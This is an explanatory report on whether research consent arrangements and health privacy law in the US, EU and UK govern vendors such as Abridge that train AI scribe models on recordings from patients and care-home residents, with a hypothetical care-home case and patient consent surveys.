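# Can research consent rules govern vendors that train AI on the records of people in care?

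## What happens to a care record when a vendor trains on it?

Care providers such as hospitals, clinics and care homes buy tools from technology companies (vendors), including ambient scribes, fall monitors and programs that converse with patients. An ambient scribe listens to a conversation between a patient and a clinician or carer and drafts the written note. Data flow to the vendor whenever staff use its tool. These deployment data, meaning data that a tool produces in everyday use, include recordings, transcripts, notes, sensor readings and the corrections that staff make. The vendor can use them to train the artificial intelligence (AI) models inside its products.

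Training of this kind is a secondary use, meaning the use of data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Medical research has developed three arrangements for secondary use when researchers cannot easily ask every person about every study. Under broad consent, people agree once to future research of a described kind. Under dynamic consent, they continue to see new uses through a digital channel and can change their choices. Under a waiver of consent, an ethics board (the independent committee that reviews research on people) can permit a study that meets set criteria to use people's data without asking them. All three are designed for researchers conducting studies. Whether they could also govern a vendor improving its product depends on what the vendor does with the data, and when.

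### One conversation, from the room to the model

Suppose a woman in her seventies sees her doctor about breathlessness, and the clinic uses an AI scribe made by the American company Abridge. The doctor starts the recording and also pauses and stops it, according to *Clinical Note-Taking Technology*, a patient information page from UC Davis Health, a Californian health system that uses Abridge. The care provider therefore decides whether to record, though the patient can usually refuse. Alvarez, interviewed in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), warned that providers do not always present the opt-out clearly.

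The audio travels to the vendor, which from then on holds a copy of the conversation. In the United States the vendor does so as a business associate, the term in the health privacy law HIPAA for a company that handles patient data on a care provider's behalf under a contract. (Data protection law in the EU and the UK has a similar division, between a "controller" who decides and a "processor" who acts on instructions.) The vendor's software turns the audio into a transcript and the transcript into a draft note, which goes back to the clinic for the doctor to review and sign. The signed note enters the medical record, under the clinic's control. Patients can read it, but they typically have no access to the audio or the transcript, as the physician Majid Afshar explained in the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*

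If the doctor corrects the draft, the vendor may receive the correction too. The University of Oklahoma's *Abridge Ambient AI*, a guide for its staff, describes how edits return to the vendor so that its AI can learn from them. Although the doctor only meant to get the record right, the edit may be the most useful part of the exchange for the vendor, because it pairs a mistake with its correction.

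The recording is then stored for as long as the provider and the vendor agree. UChicago Medicine promises in *AI in the exam room* that audio will be deleted within a week. UCLA Health keeps recordings for 14 days and UC Davis for 30. According to the Oman Observer, Microsoft stores recordings from its own scribe for up to 90 days.

While the vendor holds a recording, it may remove names, dates and other identifying details. Abridge's *Business Associate Agreement*, the standard contract under HIPAA, permits the company to use patient data for this purpose, and Commure, another health technology company, has a similar clause. Once identifying details have been removed to a legal standard, the data count as de-identified and HIPAA's restrictions no longer apply to them, even though a small risk of re-identification can remain. The vendor then stops acting for the clinic and decides for itself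 how to use the data, within whatever limits the contract sets. If the vendor made a de-identified copy on day two, deleting the recording on day 30 need not affect that copy.

The vendor then pools the copy with material from other care providers, chooses which examples to use and trains a model on them. The model runs on servers the vendor controls and drafts notes for clinics the woman has never visited. She has had no decision to make since she agreed to the recording.

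### What fine-tuning changes

A language model generates text using a very large set of numbers called weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of data, which changes its weights. For an AI scribe, one training example might be the transcript of a visit and the final note the doctor signed. The training program measures how improbable the signed note is under the model, given the transcript, then adjusts each weight slightly to make the note more probable. It repeats this over many thousands of examples. The finished model does not store the transcripts as files, but each example has had some influence on its weights, and every copy of the model retains that influence.

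Running a model, unlike training it, leaves its weights unchanged. When the scribe drafts the woman's note, the model processes her words, but once the vendor deletes the transcript and the draft, the model retains nothing of her visit. Patients who agree to "the use of AI" in their appointment are probably picturing this kind of use.

Adapting a tool for one customer falls in between. A clinic can supply a template, a doctor can ask for shorter notes, and Abridge lets clinicians adjust tone and detail with plain-language prompts. None of this requires changing the model's weights. A vendor could also fine-tune a separate copy of the model for a single hospital, which does change the weights, but the effect stays with the hospital whose patients supplied the data. The hard case for consent is the shared model, because the people whose records shape it may have no connection to the people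 who benefit from it.

### Abridge, Nvidia and the contracts underneath

On 11 June 2026 Abridge (2026) announced that it was working with the chip maker Nvidia on a foundation model (a general model on which a company builds many products) for clinical conversations. More than 300 health systems then used Abridge's tools, which supported over 100 million conversations a year. The new model starts from Nemotron, a family of models whose weights and training data Nvidia publishes, and Abridge will train it further with de-identified data. These data come through Abridge's own platform, according to Invezz's *Nvidia teams up with Abridge to build AI model for healthcare* (2026).

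Abridge plans to use clinical data at every stage of training, not only in fine-tuning, so that the model has clinical knowledge from early on. Developers usually start with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text in general, then do mid-training on narrower material, and finish with post-training, which includes fine-tuning and teaches the model particular tasks. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Taps Abridge to Train AI on Real Doctor Visits* reports that the finished model will run only inside Abridge's platform and that the Wall Street Journal expected it before the end of 2026. Abridge intends to run it on its own hardware, partly to limit how far patient data travel.

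Companies want conversations, even though so much medical text already exists, because general models miss what people say in the room. A clinical note is compressed, and billing requirements shape much of it. The conversation includes the treatment options the doctor weighed aloud and the history that never reached the chart. Abridge had already built its own speech recognition because off-the-shelf tools were not accurate enough for medical talk, its director of applied science told the Journal. In Fierce Healthcare's *Nvidia, Abridge collaborate to develop healthcare-specific AI model*, Abridge's chief executive, Shiv Rao, also cited speed and the need to "control our destiny" by owning more of the technology.

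These reasons are plausible, but they are also commercial. Nvidia is an investor in Abridge, and the announcement gives no measurement of how much better a model performs after learning from real visits. The technical argument may be even stronger for care homes, since ordinary training data contains little speech from people who have had a stroke or have advanced dementia. If so, the people with the most to gain from a better model would include those least able to agree to its training.

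Abridge's standard terms for clinicians, last updated in November 2025, make the clinician "solely responsible to obtain Your patient's consent". That consent covers collecting, storing and processing patient data so that Abridge can provide its service; the clause does not mention training. The company also takes a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free" licence to content that clinicians upload, for any purpose that its privacy policy and the law allow. Health information that HIPAA protects falls instead under the business associate agreement, which prevails if it conflicts with the terms. In that agreement, the care provider warrants that it has obtained every permission the law requires. Only the two parties acquire rights under the agreement, so a patient could not enforce it.

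A patient would not learn much from the company either. Abridge's privacy policy (2025) does not cover what hospitals store in its systems, and it refers patients to their own provider for notices and for requests to see or delete data.

These are standard terms, and hospital contracts may differ. Abridge's *Master Services Agreement (MSA)* for US government buyers is stricter on some points. The customer owns its data, including the de-identified version, and Abridge may not train AI on customer data without written authorisation from the agency's contracting officer. However, the next sentence of the agreement allows Abridge to train on de-identified data for models that serve orders under the agreement. The customer also grants Abridge a perpetual licence to the de-identified data, which survives the end of the contract. Abridge owns the outputs it creates from those data, which could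 include a trained model. A single agreement signed by the agency therefore covers the data of every patient it treats, including future patients.

Some vendors say their models do not learn from patient data, while others want to use the recordings to improve their systems, according to *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article in the New York State Bar Association's *Health Law Journal*. Care providers also make promises about data use. UChicago Medicine, an Abridge customer, tells patients there is "no secondary data use". Kaiser Permanente, another customer, with 24,600 physicians on the platform by one estimate, says the data it collects do not train AI models, The Markup reported. It is therefore unclear how many of the 100 million yearly conversations are open to training, and Abridge's announcement does not give a figure.

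A vendor could truthfully say that it never trains on patient data and still train on de-identified data, since many contracts distinguish the two. CPCMG's *Ambient Documentation (Abridge)*, patient information written for a medical group's practices, is more open about this. It states that patient data are used only to document the visit, but that Abridge may use de-identified data for research and development. Patients have already sued over AI scribes that recorded them without clear permission.

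### Beyond the consulting room

Someone starts the recording when a doctor's visit begins and stops it when the visit ends, but other forms of care have less clear boundaries. Abridge now offers its tool to hospital nurses, who talk with patients while they wash, turn and medicate them, and it is connecting the tool to "smart rooms". One partner, Artisight, uses cameras and computer vision to monitor patients. Lazarus (2026), in *Abridge wants to be the operating system for medicine*, reported that the two products together give staff a continuous feed of sensor data and documentation throughout a hospital stay.

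Care providers also use similar equipment where people live. Some care homes install acoustic monitors to detect cries or falls at night, and motion sensors that alert staff when a resident leaves bed. Home-care workers dictate notes on a phone in the client's kitchen, and social workers use transcription tools to write up visits. Recording in these places also picks up non-clinical talk, which can include a quarrel between spouses or a neighbour's visit. A resident who wants to avoid the microphone may have no other room to go to.

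People under this kind of care are often vulnerable, and their vulnerability depends on their situation. One source is impaired capacity. Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information needed for a particular decision and to communicate a choice, so a man with moderate dementia may be able to choose his own meals and visitors but not to follow what training a model on his voice would involve. Another source is dependence on the service. A woman who needs help to get out of bed cannot easily change provider because she dislikes its software, and she may not want to annoy the person who lifts her. Fear of consequences can also make anyone agreeable, for instance a parent under assessment by social services or a psychiatric patient hoping for discharge. Young people are vulnerable too, since adults decide for them and they live longest with the result; two children's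 hospitals appear in the customer list beside Abridge's *CVE-2026-109618/9*, a security notice from late 2026. The same person can be vulnerable in several of these ways at once, or in none of them a month later.

### An invented care-home group

In a hypothetical example, a vendor supplies a voice note-taking tool to a group of care homes with 1,000 residents. Carers keep the tool on while they work, and it drafts the daily care notes. Four hundred of the residents lack the capacity to decide about data use. The vendor wants to fine-tune its model on the recordings every quarter and run the improved model for all its customers.

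The other 600 residents can decide for themselves, but they live in the homes and rely on the staff who would be asking. For the 400, someone else would have to decide or give a view, if the law allows that for this purpose. The recordings also contain the voices of carers, visiting relatives and other residents, so refusing does not keep a person out of a neighbour's recording.

Because the vendor trains four times a year, a resident's answer in January also has to hold in April, July and October, for data that did not exist when the resident gave it. During the year, some residents will lose the capacity to consent, some will die and new residents will move in. A woman who moves in during May will find the tool already in use, and the records of her first weeks will be available for the July round.

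## Do research ethics rules reach the vendor at all?

If the invented care-home group is in the United States, the vendor can probably run its first quarterly round of fine-tuning without any ethics board knowing about it. American rules on broad consent and waivers of consent are part of the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with people, so they do not apply to activities the Common Rule does not cover. Some researchers choose to use dynamic consent, but the Common Rule does not require it. In the European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom, more law applies to the vendor, but most of it is data protection law, which does not usually require a company to go to an ethics board either.

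### Four questions under the Common Rule

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares the Common Rule with other federal agencies and publishes its own copy at 45 CFR part 46. Institutions have had to follow the current version, the 2018 Requirements, since January 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). For a hospital unsure whether the rule covers a quality project, HHS lists four questions to ask in order: whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, whether an exemption applies, and whether the government funds the work or the institution has otherwise agreed to follow the rule. Quarterly fine-tuning could fall outside the rule at any of these steps.

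HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The vendor's work is certainly systematic, but whether it aims at generalizable knowledge is harder to judge. NIH (2021), the government's medical research agency, takes generalizable knowledge to mean knowledge that reaches beyond the institutions running the project. On that reading, tuning a model in these homes and selling it to others looks like research. But the vendor can reply that it is making a product, that it will publish nothing, and that nobody can read knowledge out of a model's weights.

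HHS's examples of improvement work outside the rule do not fit the vendor well. In one, a radiology clinic keeps a database of radiation doses to check that a practice already shown to reduce over-exposure is working. In another, affiliated hospitals adopt a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and count the errors afterwards. In both cases, institutions are checking a proven method on their own patients. An untested intervention, brought in partly to collect scientific evidence about how well it works, can be research even when it also improves care. An intention to publish does not settle whether a project is research, since people publish accounts of ordinary projects and also do research that they never publish. The ethics board of the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga treats money from an organisation with a commercial interest in the results as one sign of research, which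 would make the vendor's work look more like research. Even so, routine retraining with no study question is probably outside the definition. Comparing the old and new models across the homes to find out whether the new one misses fewer falls would probably be inside it, but the vendor decides which of these to do and what to call it.

A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information by interacting with the person, or about whom the investigator obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. Information is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is. A raw recording of a carer greeting a resident by name is identifiable. A transcript without names and other identifying details may not be, and HHS says that analyzing non-identifiable data involves no human subjects, even if the analysis is research. A resident who dies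 before the vendor trains on her records is not a human subject of that training, although HIPAA protects the records for 50 years after her death.

The reason for making the recording also matters. According to OHRP (2018), the HHS office that oversees the Common Rule, people are human subjects if investigators obtain information by interacting with them for research purposes, even if the investigators then replace the names with codes. This does not apply to the care-home tool, because carers switch it on to write the daily notes. If the vendor asked carers to keep residents talking for ten more minutes to collect samples of slurred speech, the collection itself would start to look like research.

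When research does involve human subjects, the Common Rule still exempts secondary research in which the investigator only collects and analyses identifiable health information, if HIPAA regulates that use as "health care operations", "research" or public health work. SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on protecting research subjects, explains the reasoning in its *Recommendations on the Interpretation and Application of §_.104(d)(4) the "HIPAA Exemption"*. HIPAA normally requires a researcher to obtain each patient's written authorisation, or a waiver from an ethics board or a privacy board (a similar committee concerned only with privacy), and the agencies thought it burdensome to require the Common Rule's protections as well.

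That reasoning holds for projects that HIPAA treats as research. It is weaker for "operations", which need neither authorisation nor a waiver. SACHRP explained that the two laws define research in the same words but apply the definition differently. Under the Common Rule a project is research if any of its purposes is research, whereas under HIPAA only the main purpose counts. A project that is mainly quality improvement and partly research is therefore research under the Common Rule and operations under HIPAA. The exemption then removes it from the Common Rule, and HIPAA requires no permission from the patient or a board. SACHRP also expected research staff or, less desirably, the researchers themselves to decide whether a project qualifies.

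The committee would let a vendor use this exemption as a business associate only if it really does a business associate's work, has signed the contract, and uses only the data it received for that work. The committee also thought the exemption should cover data that arrive after a project begins, which would suit a vendor that returns to the same homes every quarter.

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The vendor pays for its own training, and even if Medicare and Medicaid pay for residents' care, that does not make the government a sponsor of the vendor's research. Some universities and hospitals promise to apply the rule to all their research, whoever funds it, but a care-home group with no research office has little reason to do so. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own regulations for studies of the products it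 regulates, whoever funds them. Under those regulations, an ethics board must review a study even if the board waives consent. A vendor testing software that detects falls or predicts illness might be subject to them, but one whose tool only drafts notes probably would not.

SACHRP addressed AI directly in July 2022, in advice published by HHS. It said developers were relying on exemptions written before large-scale AI was common, and concluded that much AI research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people involved. The committee was describing work that the rule recognises as research, and the rule applies even less to a vendor's private product work.

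### What HIPAA lets the vendor do

HIPAA applies to the vendor more directly, if it covers the care home. It covers health care providers that bill or carry out certain other transactions electronically, as most do. A residential home whose residents pay privately might not be covered, and state law and the contract would then govern the recordings made there. The rest of this report assumes that HIPAA covers the group.

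The group may use residents' identifiable records without their authorisation for treatment, payment and health care operations. Treatment covers providing, coordinating or managing care, including the daily notes, and payment includes billing. Operations is the loosest category. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions*, the government's online text of the regulations as of August 2026, lists quality assessment, staff review, audits, business planning and general administration under it. Quality work counts only if generalizable knowledge is not the main purpose of any resulting study. All of these activities must also be "of the covered entity", meaning the care provider, and relate to its functions as a provider.

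The vendor's rights derive from the provider's. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a business associate contract may not authorise the vendor to use the data in a way that would be unlawful for the provider, except that the vendor may use data for its own "proper management and administration" and may provide data aggregation. The contract must also name the permitted uses. According to Bloomberg BNA (2014), someone asked HHS to address data mining specifically when the privacy rule was still a proposal, and the department replied that vendors should use patient data only for purposes the contract identifies.

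Data aggregation lets a vendor combine identifiable data from several customers only for analyses that relate to those customers' own health care operations. This is narrower than a general permission to pool recordings and train AI on them. HHS added data aggregation so that providers could hire a company for quality assurance and comparisons. For example, a vendor could tell three care-home groups which of them has the most night-time falls. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns that a vendor with permission to aggregate may still lack permission to use the same data for broader AI development.

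Lawyers disagree mainly about how much "operations" covers. The vendor's best argument is that it trains on the homes' behalf, because better notes are a quality improvement for the homes and they cannot get them without a better model. It might add that maintaining its own product is part of its "proper management and administration". But the regulation refers to the provider's activities, and a model sold to every customer is the vendor's business. In *AI Contracts in Health Care*, the law firm Foley & Lardner tells AI companies that they need "a strong case" that model training is part of the provider's own operations, and that otherwise they need each patient's authorisation. It adds that phrases such as "improving services" are too vague to establish this.

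Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) is stricter, advising against any training of general-purpose models on protected health information. It would limit other training to closed, proprietary systems developed by or for the provider, and only after a check of the HIPAA permissions. The privacy group EPIC uses the same categories. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), it told HHS that putting patient data through an AI system must fall under treatment, payment, operations or another permitted use, or have the patient's authorisation. The vendor could therefore reasonably argue that tuning a separate copy of the model for this group of homes alone counts as operations, but that argument would be weak for the shared model in the invented case. Getting this wrong can lead to civil, administrative or criminal penalties, according to Holland & Hart's *Use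 of PHI for Non-Patient Purposes* (2020).

The vendor can avoid the argument by de-identifying the recordings. HIPAA's list of operations includes "creating de-identified health information", so the care home may do this without asking residents, and may permit the vendor to do it. HHS's *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate*, a 2008 answer about companies that exchange health records, explains that de-identifying data is itself a use of protected data, so the vendor's contract must authorize it. Once the data meet the legal standard, the vendor may use them "for any purpose", subject to other laws. The vendor can meet the standard by removing 18 kinds of identifier, provided it does not know that what remains could identify someone, or by having a qualified expert determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. The 18 include voice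 prints, so a vendor that wants to train on the sound of residents' speech, rather than on transcripts, would probably need the expert.

De-identification therefore takes the recordings out of HIPAA and, usually, the residents out of the Common Rule's definition of a human subject, though it may work less well for a trained model than it does on paper. For residents, the important decision is then whether the contract lets the vendor de-identify the recordings, and the person who signs it may not notice that permission. Morgan Lewis tells providers to watch for these permissions because many vendors' contracts now contain them. A care home that does notice can forbid de-identification in the business associate agreement. According to Foley & Lardner, the vendor then probably may not do it, even if the commercial contract allows it.

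Few providers seem to monitor data sharing closely. Kusterbeck describes a study in which Jackson, Kaplan and colleagues interviewed and surveyed 24 informatics leaders at American health care organisations. Most of the organisations had no specific policy on sharing clinical data with outsiders, including companies, and several of the people in charge of sharing did not know whether a policy existed. Patients were mostly not told about the sharing. The study is small, but its participants should have known their organisations' policies. At one organisation, the ethics board reviewed every outside request for data, whether or not it was for research, so a provider can evidently choose to close the gap.

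### The same vendor in Europe and Britain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, assigns duties according to who decides how the data are used. The care-home group is the controller, and the vendor is a processor while it drafts notes on the group's instructions. If the vendor starts deciding for itself what the data are used for, as it does when it trains a model for all its customers, it becomes a controller for that part of the work. It must then tell people what it is doing, respond to their requests and answer to the regulator, even if its contract calls it a processor. Under HIPAA, by contrast, a contract can help the vendor get outside the law's scope.

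One of those obligations is purpose limitation, which bars a controller from further processing data in a way incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Health data also need a specific legal condition on top of the ordinary legal basis. The condition for providing care covers the daily notes, but it would be difficult to extend to a product for other customers. The vendor could ask for explicit consent, which 400 of the residents cannot give, or say that it is doing scientific research.

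The research label is useful in Europe. The GDPR treats further use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the controller applies safeguards, and it has a separate condition for research with health data. That condition depends on EU or national law, so the answer can differ between France and Poland. In the UK, the research must also be in the public interest. The GDPR's preamble interprets "scientific research" broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. The UK went further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which put a definition in the law itself that covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, commercial or not. Most of the Act's data protection changes took effect in February 2026. Under that definition, a vendor investigating how to transcribe speech after a stroke, with a method and a result that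 others could check, has a reasonable claim to be doing research, while one that adds another quarter's recordings to an existing pipeline has a weaker one.

American and European vendors therefore have opposite incentives. An American vendor gains by describing its training as product improvement, because research can require review by an ethics board. A European vendor may gain by describing the same training as research, because that loosens the limits on reusing data, and data protection rules do not generally require an ethics board's approval in return.

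In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would recognise AI development as a possible "legitimate interest" of a company and allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if the developer had tried to keep it out. Even if the Parliament and member states adopted the proposal unchanged, it would do little for an ambient scribe company, which collects health data on purpose. The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, matters more because it lets companies apply to reuse health data for purposes that include training and testing algorithms. A public body decides on each application, the company works on the data in a secure environment, and people can opt out. Most of these provisions apply from March 2029, and they don't provide for any review of the data a vendor already holds through its own tool.

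England also has a duty of confidentiality, which judges developed separately from data protection law. Staff can rely on a patient's implied agreement when they share information for that patient's own care, but usually not when a company wants it for another purpose. Research ethics committees review research involving adults who lack capacity, among other groups, so a vendor that calls its work research for data protection purposes might also need a committee's review.

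In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which is mainly about using the tools safely, NHS England asks organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment, follow the NHS's clinical safety standards and check whether a product counts as a medical device. A product that uses generative AI to write summaries is likely to count as one. The impact assessment has to describe why the data is being processed, so it should reveal any plan to train on the recordings. The data protection officer who advises on it is concerned with compliance, which is a narrower job than an ethics board's. A private care home with no NHS contract may never consult the guidance.

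### Does the line deserve its importance?

Much depends on whether training counts as "research", which raises the question of whether the distinction between research and ordinary care matters morally. Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and colleagues argued in 2013 that it does not. If they are right, an activity's label is a poor guide to how much oversight it needs. They were writing about a learning health care system, in which hospitals routinely study the care they give and use the results to improve it. People usually defend special rules for research by saying that it exposes patients to extra risk for other people's benefit, while ordinary care serves the patient. Kass and colleagues replied that doctors prescribe many treatments without good evidence, and that hospitals reorganise wards and introduce procedures with no outside review, so a patient may be at more risk from an untested policy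 than from a careful comparison of two common drugs.

Instead of the label, Faden, Kass and colleagues proposed a set of obligations for the whole system. Institutions and clinicians should respect patients' rights, give each patient the best care they can, avoid imposing non-clinical burdens, reduce unfair inequalities and keep learning. Patients have an obligation to contribute to the common purpose of improving care. A vendor could argue that it therefore doesn't need to ask patients for consent, since they ought to help the system learn and the scribe is part of the system.

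Evans (2023), in *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, gives some support to that position for different reasons. Consent to research on existing records is a newer norm than most people suppose. In 1977 a federal commission found that medical researchers routinely used clinical records without it. Evans also thinks that consent can bias the data from which medical AI learns, and would rather put strong duties of care on the people who handle health information. The care-home case supports the concern about bias, because a model trained only on the 600 residents who can agree would probably become worse at understanding the other 400.

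But both arguments depend on who owes what to whom. A nurse who reviews falls on her own ward owes a duty to her patients, who are likely to benefit from what she learns. The vendor owes its duties to its customer and its shareholders. It may sell the improved model to a hospital in another state, keep its licence after the homes cancel the contract, or raise its prices. Matthew McCoy, a medical ethicist whom Kusterbeck interviewed, described the danger as exploitation, in which patients bear the risks of sharing data while companies and health systems take the benefits. Jackson found it ironic that ethics boards examine academic research much more closely than these commercial arrangements.

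The difference in interests is real, but it doesn't match the line in the regulations. Drug companies do research for profit under full ethics review, while a hospital's improvement project may be mostly about its budget. Kass and Faden are right that "generalizable knowledge" is the wrong test. But their alternative does not excuse the vendor, because the patient's obligation to contribute is part of a system that owes the patient something in return. A company relying on that obligation would have to accept the system's other duties too, including some outside check on how it meets them. As the invented case shows, whether anyone now makes that check depends on the country, the funding and the form of the data.

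| What happens with the recordings | Main rules | Who reviews it before training |
|---|---|---|
| US: the vendor tunes a separate copy for these homes, using identifiable recordings | HIPAA, arguably as the homes' own operations | The care-home group, when it signs the contract |
| US: the vendor tunes its shared model on identifiable recordings | HIPAA, and probably not as operations | Each resident or their representative, through authorisation; for research, an ethics or privacy board can waive this |
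| US: the vendor de-identifies the recordings with the group's permission, then tunes the shared model | The contract and any state law, once the data meet HIPAA's standard | Nobody outside the two organisations |
| US: a university joins with a federal grant and studies identifiable recordings | HIPAA and the Common Rule, unless an exemption applies | An ethics board, or the university's research office if the work is exempt |
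| US: the homes take private payment only and do not bill electronically | State privacy law and the contract | Usually nobody |
| EU: the vendor tunes its shared model on recordings that can identify residents | GDPR, with the vendor as a controller | The vendor itself, with its data protection officer; a regulator if high risks remain |
| England: the vendor does the same | UK GDPR and the duty of confidentiality | As in the EU, plus a research ethics committee if the work is research that includes the 400 residents without capacity |
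| EU from 2029: the vendor applies for other providers' health data | European Health Data Space Regulation | A public health data access body |

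## Do patients still agree once they are told about the vendor?

American vendors can often train on de-identified recordings without outside review, so a request to record may be the only point at which a patient or resident has a choice. Most people agree, usually after hearing very little, and researchers have begun to test whether they still agree after a fuller explanation.

### What people hear before the recording starts

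Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) reviewed public documents from health care organisations for *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*. They found that doctors in American health systems most often ask for consent aloud at the visit, and that written forms are the second most common method. In their own material, vendors mostly left consent to the hospital.

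The law does little to make the consent conversation longer. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, Gerke and Simon (2025) argue that the American doctrine of informed consent concerns treatments and procedures, so it probably doesn't oblige a doctor to explain a tool that only writes notes. State and federal wiretapping laws may still require agreement to the recording itself. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) read 74 official documents in English, 13 of them about AI scribes, and found that the scribe documents call for notice more consistently than for consent. Australia's safety commission accepts posters in the waiting room, while the privacy commissioner in Saskatchewan, Canada, expects express written consent and asks whether staff could take notes by hand for a patient who refuses. Few of the documents specify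 who would do that extra work.

British general practitioners (GPs) also differ in whether they ask for consent. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 of them in August 2025 for *Ambient AI in primary care*. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 63% routinely asked for consent. One who did not ask compared the scribe to a Dictaphone. But a doctor dictating a letter records only their own voice, while a scribe also records the patient's and sends it to a company.

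*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June 2026. Seventy-two per cent said a provider should tell them if AI takes notes during an appointment. Fifty-three per cent felt they had little or no say over AI in their care, and 46% did not know whether a provider had ever used it on them. Pew asked about the use of AI, so the survey does not show how people would feel about vendors training AI on their records.

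Some clinicians could not explain the data arrangements to a patient who asked. Kaiser Permanente requires its mental health staff to obtain consent before recording, but several of them told American Community Media, in a June 2026 article published by The Markup, that the process leaves out how long recordings last, where the company keeps them and who can listen. They said managers had not answered their questions. One of them, the social worker Ilana Marcucci-Morris, sits on a union bargaining committee and so has a wider dispute with Kaiser. Kaiser replied that it records no one without their knowledge and consent. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an observation and interview study, many doctors also struggled to answer questions about storage, access and breaches.

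### Telling patients more at NYU Langone

Lawrence's team studied a pilot of ambient scribes at NYU Langone Health, a large academic health system in New York. In 2024, they emailed 34 clinicians in the pilot, and 18 agreed to be observed at work and interviewed. Separately, the team recruited 103 NYU Langone patients through a commercial research app. All said they had had a visit with a scribe, and each received $30 for an hour-long survey.

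The survey offered a short and a long version of the request for consent. After basic information about the tool, 84 of the 103 patients (81.6%) agreed to its use. After details about the AI's features, data storage and the involvement of companies, 57 (55.3%) agreed, about a third fewer. The longer version added all these details at once, so the result does not show which of them put people off.

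Of the 103 patients surveyed, 61 (59.2%) did not want their data shared with the company that made the tool, and 57 agreed to the scribe after the long explanation. These groups add up to 118, so at least 15 patients must have accepted the scribe while not wanting the vendor to have their data. Perhaps they had not understood that the scribe works by sending data to the vendor, or perhaps they disliked this and put up with it. Either way, accepting the scribe did not mean they agreed to what the vendor does.

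Patients who agree to be recorded may also censor what they say. While 63.1% said they would behave no differently in a routine physical examination, 35.0% said they would censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illegal activity. Almost all the patients (99 of 103) said it was important to know how the audio was used and where it went, and 101 wanted to know who had access. A doctor in the study became uneasy when the product team said it would store data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the technology.

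The sample is a poor match for care home residents. The patients' average age was 37, only three gave an age of 60 or over (a third gave no age), and more than 80% had finished college. All had joined a research app and could answer in English. They were answering a survey, with no doctor waiting for a reply. The 55.3% agreed to a scribe after a fuller explanation, which is different from agreeing to model training.

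People seem to mention the vendor less often when nobody prompts them. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,514 Reddit posts that expressed concerns about AI in health care. About 13% were mainly about how developers train medical models, and fewer than 1% were about sharing data with third parties. Reddit's medical forums include many health workers, so this is weak evidence about patients, but it fits the NYU finding that objections appear once someone describes the arrangement.

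### How Kaiser can have almost no refusals

Kaiser Permanente doctors in Northern California used a scribe in 2,576,627 patient encounters between October 2023 and December 2024. Fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when the clinics used standard notices such as signs or a spoken explanation, according to a programme evaluation cited by Lawrence and colleagues. At NYU, 44.7% did not agree after the long explanation. The two figures are compatible because the patients were in different positions and had different information.

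Kaiser's patients were told much less. The clinics offered a one-page handout, put up posters and asked for consent at the visit, according to the American Medical Association's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*. This is closest to the short version at NYU, but 18.4% of patients did not agree even to that, so information explains only part of the gap.

Much of the rest probably comes from how hard it is to refuse. Saying no to a doctor who has just asked for help with the paperwork is harder than declining with a click in a survey. When Kaiser surveyed 118 patients after visits with the scribe, 8% reported some discomfort, at least sixteen times the refusal rate. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) found more reluctance at Stanford. They surveyed 2,202 patients, most aged 70 or over, whose clinicians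 had used a scribe. While 73.6% would want it at a future visit with the same provider, 18.9% would not. The Stanford team did not ask about privacy, so some patients who liked the tool might have answered differently had they thought about the company behind it.

Some patients who would probably refuse are never asked, so they aren't counted as refusals. NYU clinicians described a "gut feeling" for which patients would dislike the scribe, and doctors in the primary care study sometimes chose not to introduce it. Of the British GPs who do ask, 89% estimated that no more than a tenth of their patients decline.

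Kaiser's patients also agreed to less than the hypothetical care-home vendor wants. Kaiser, which denies using patient data to train AI, had looked for a scribe that did not need such data for training. The low refusal rate is good evidence that people will accept a note-taking tool from a doctor they know, but it can't show that they would let a vendor use the recordings to build a product.

### Refusing a doctor, and refusing a screen

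In The Markup's article on Kaiser, Marcucci-Morris says the company trains staff to present the scribe as a way to reduce doctors' burnout and give them more time with their families, so patients feel guilty about declining. When her colleague Ligia Pacheco was a patient, her doctor announced the recording without asking. The doctor stopped it when Pacheco refused, but seemed so uncomfortable afterwards that Pacheco later changed doctors. Gerke and Simon discuss a hypothetical patient who has already declined on a form but gives in when the doctor says, "I rely on this technology." The patient had planned to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms were causing new symptoms, but now does not ask.

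A doctor's recommendation doesn't persuade every patient to consent. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed 55 patients at an English fracture clinic for *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*. About a third said a clinician's recommendation would make them more likely to consent, while 11% said it would make them less likely. Fewer than half (48%) expected to opt in.

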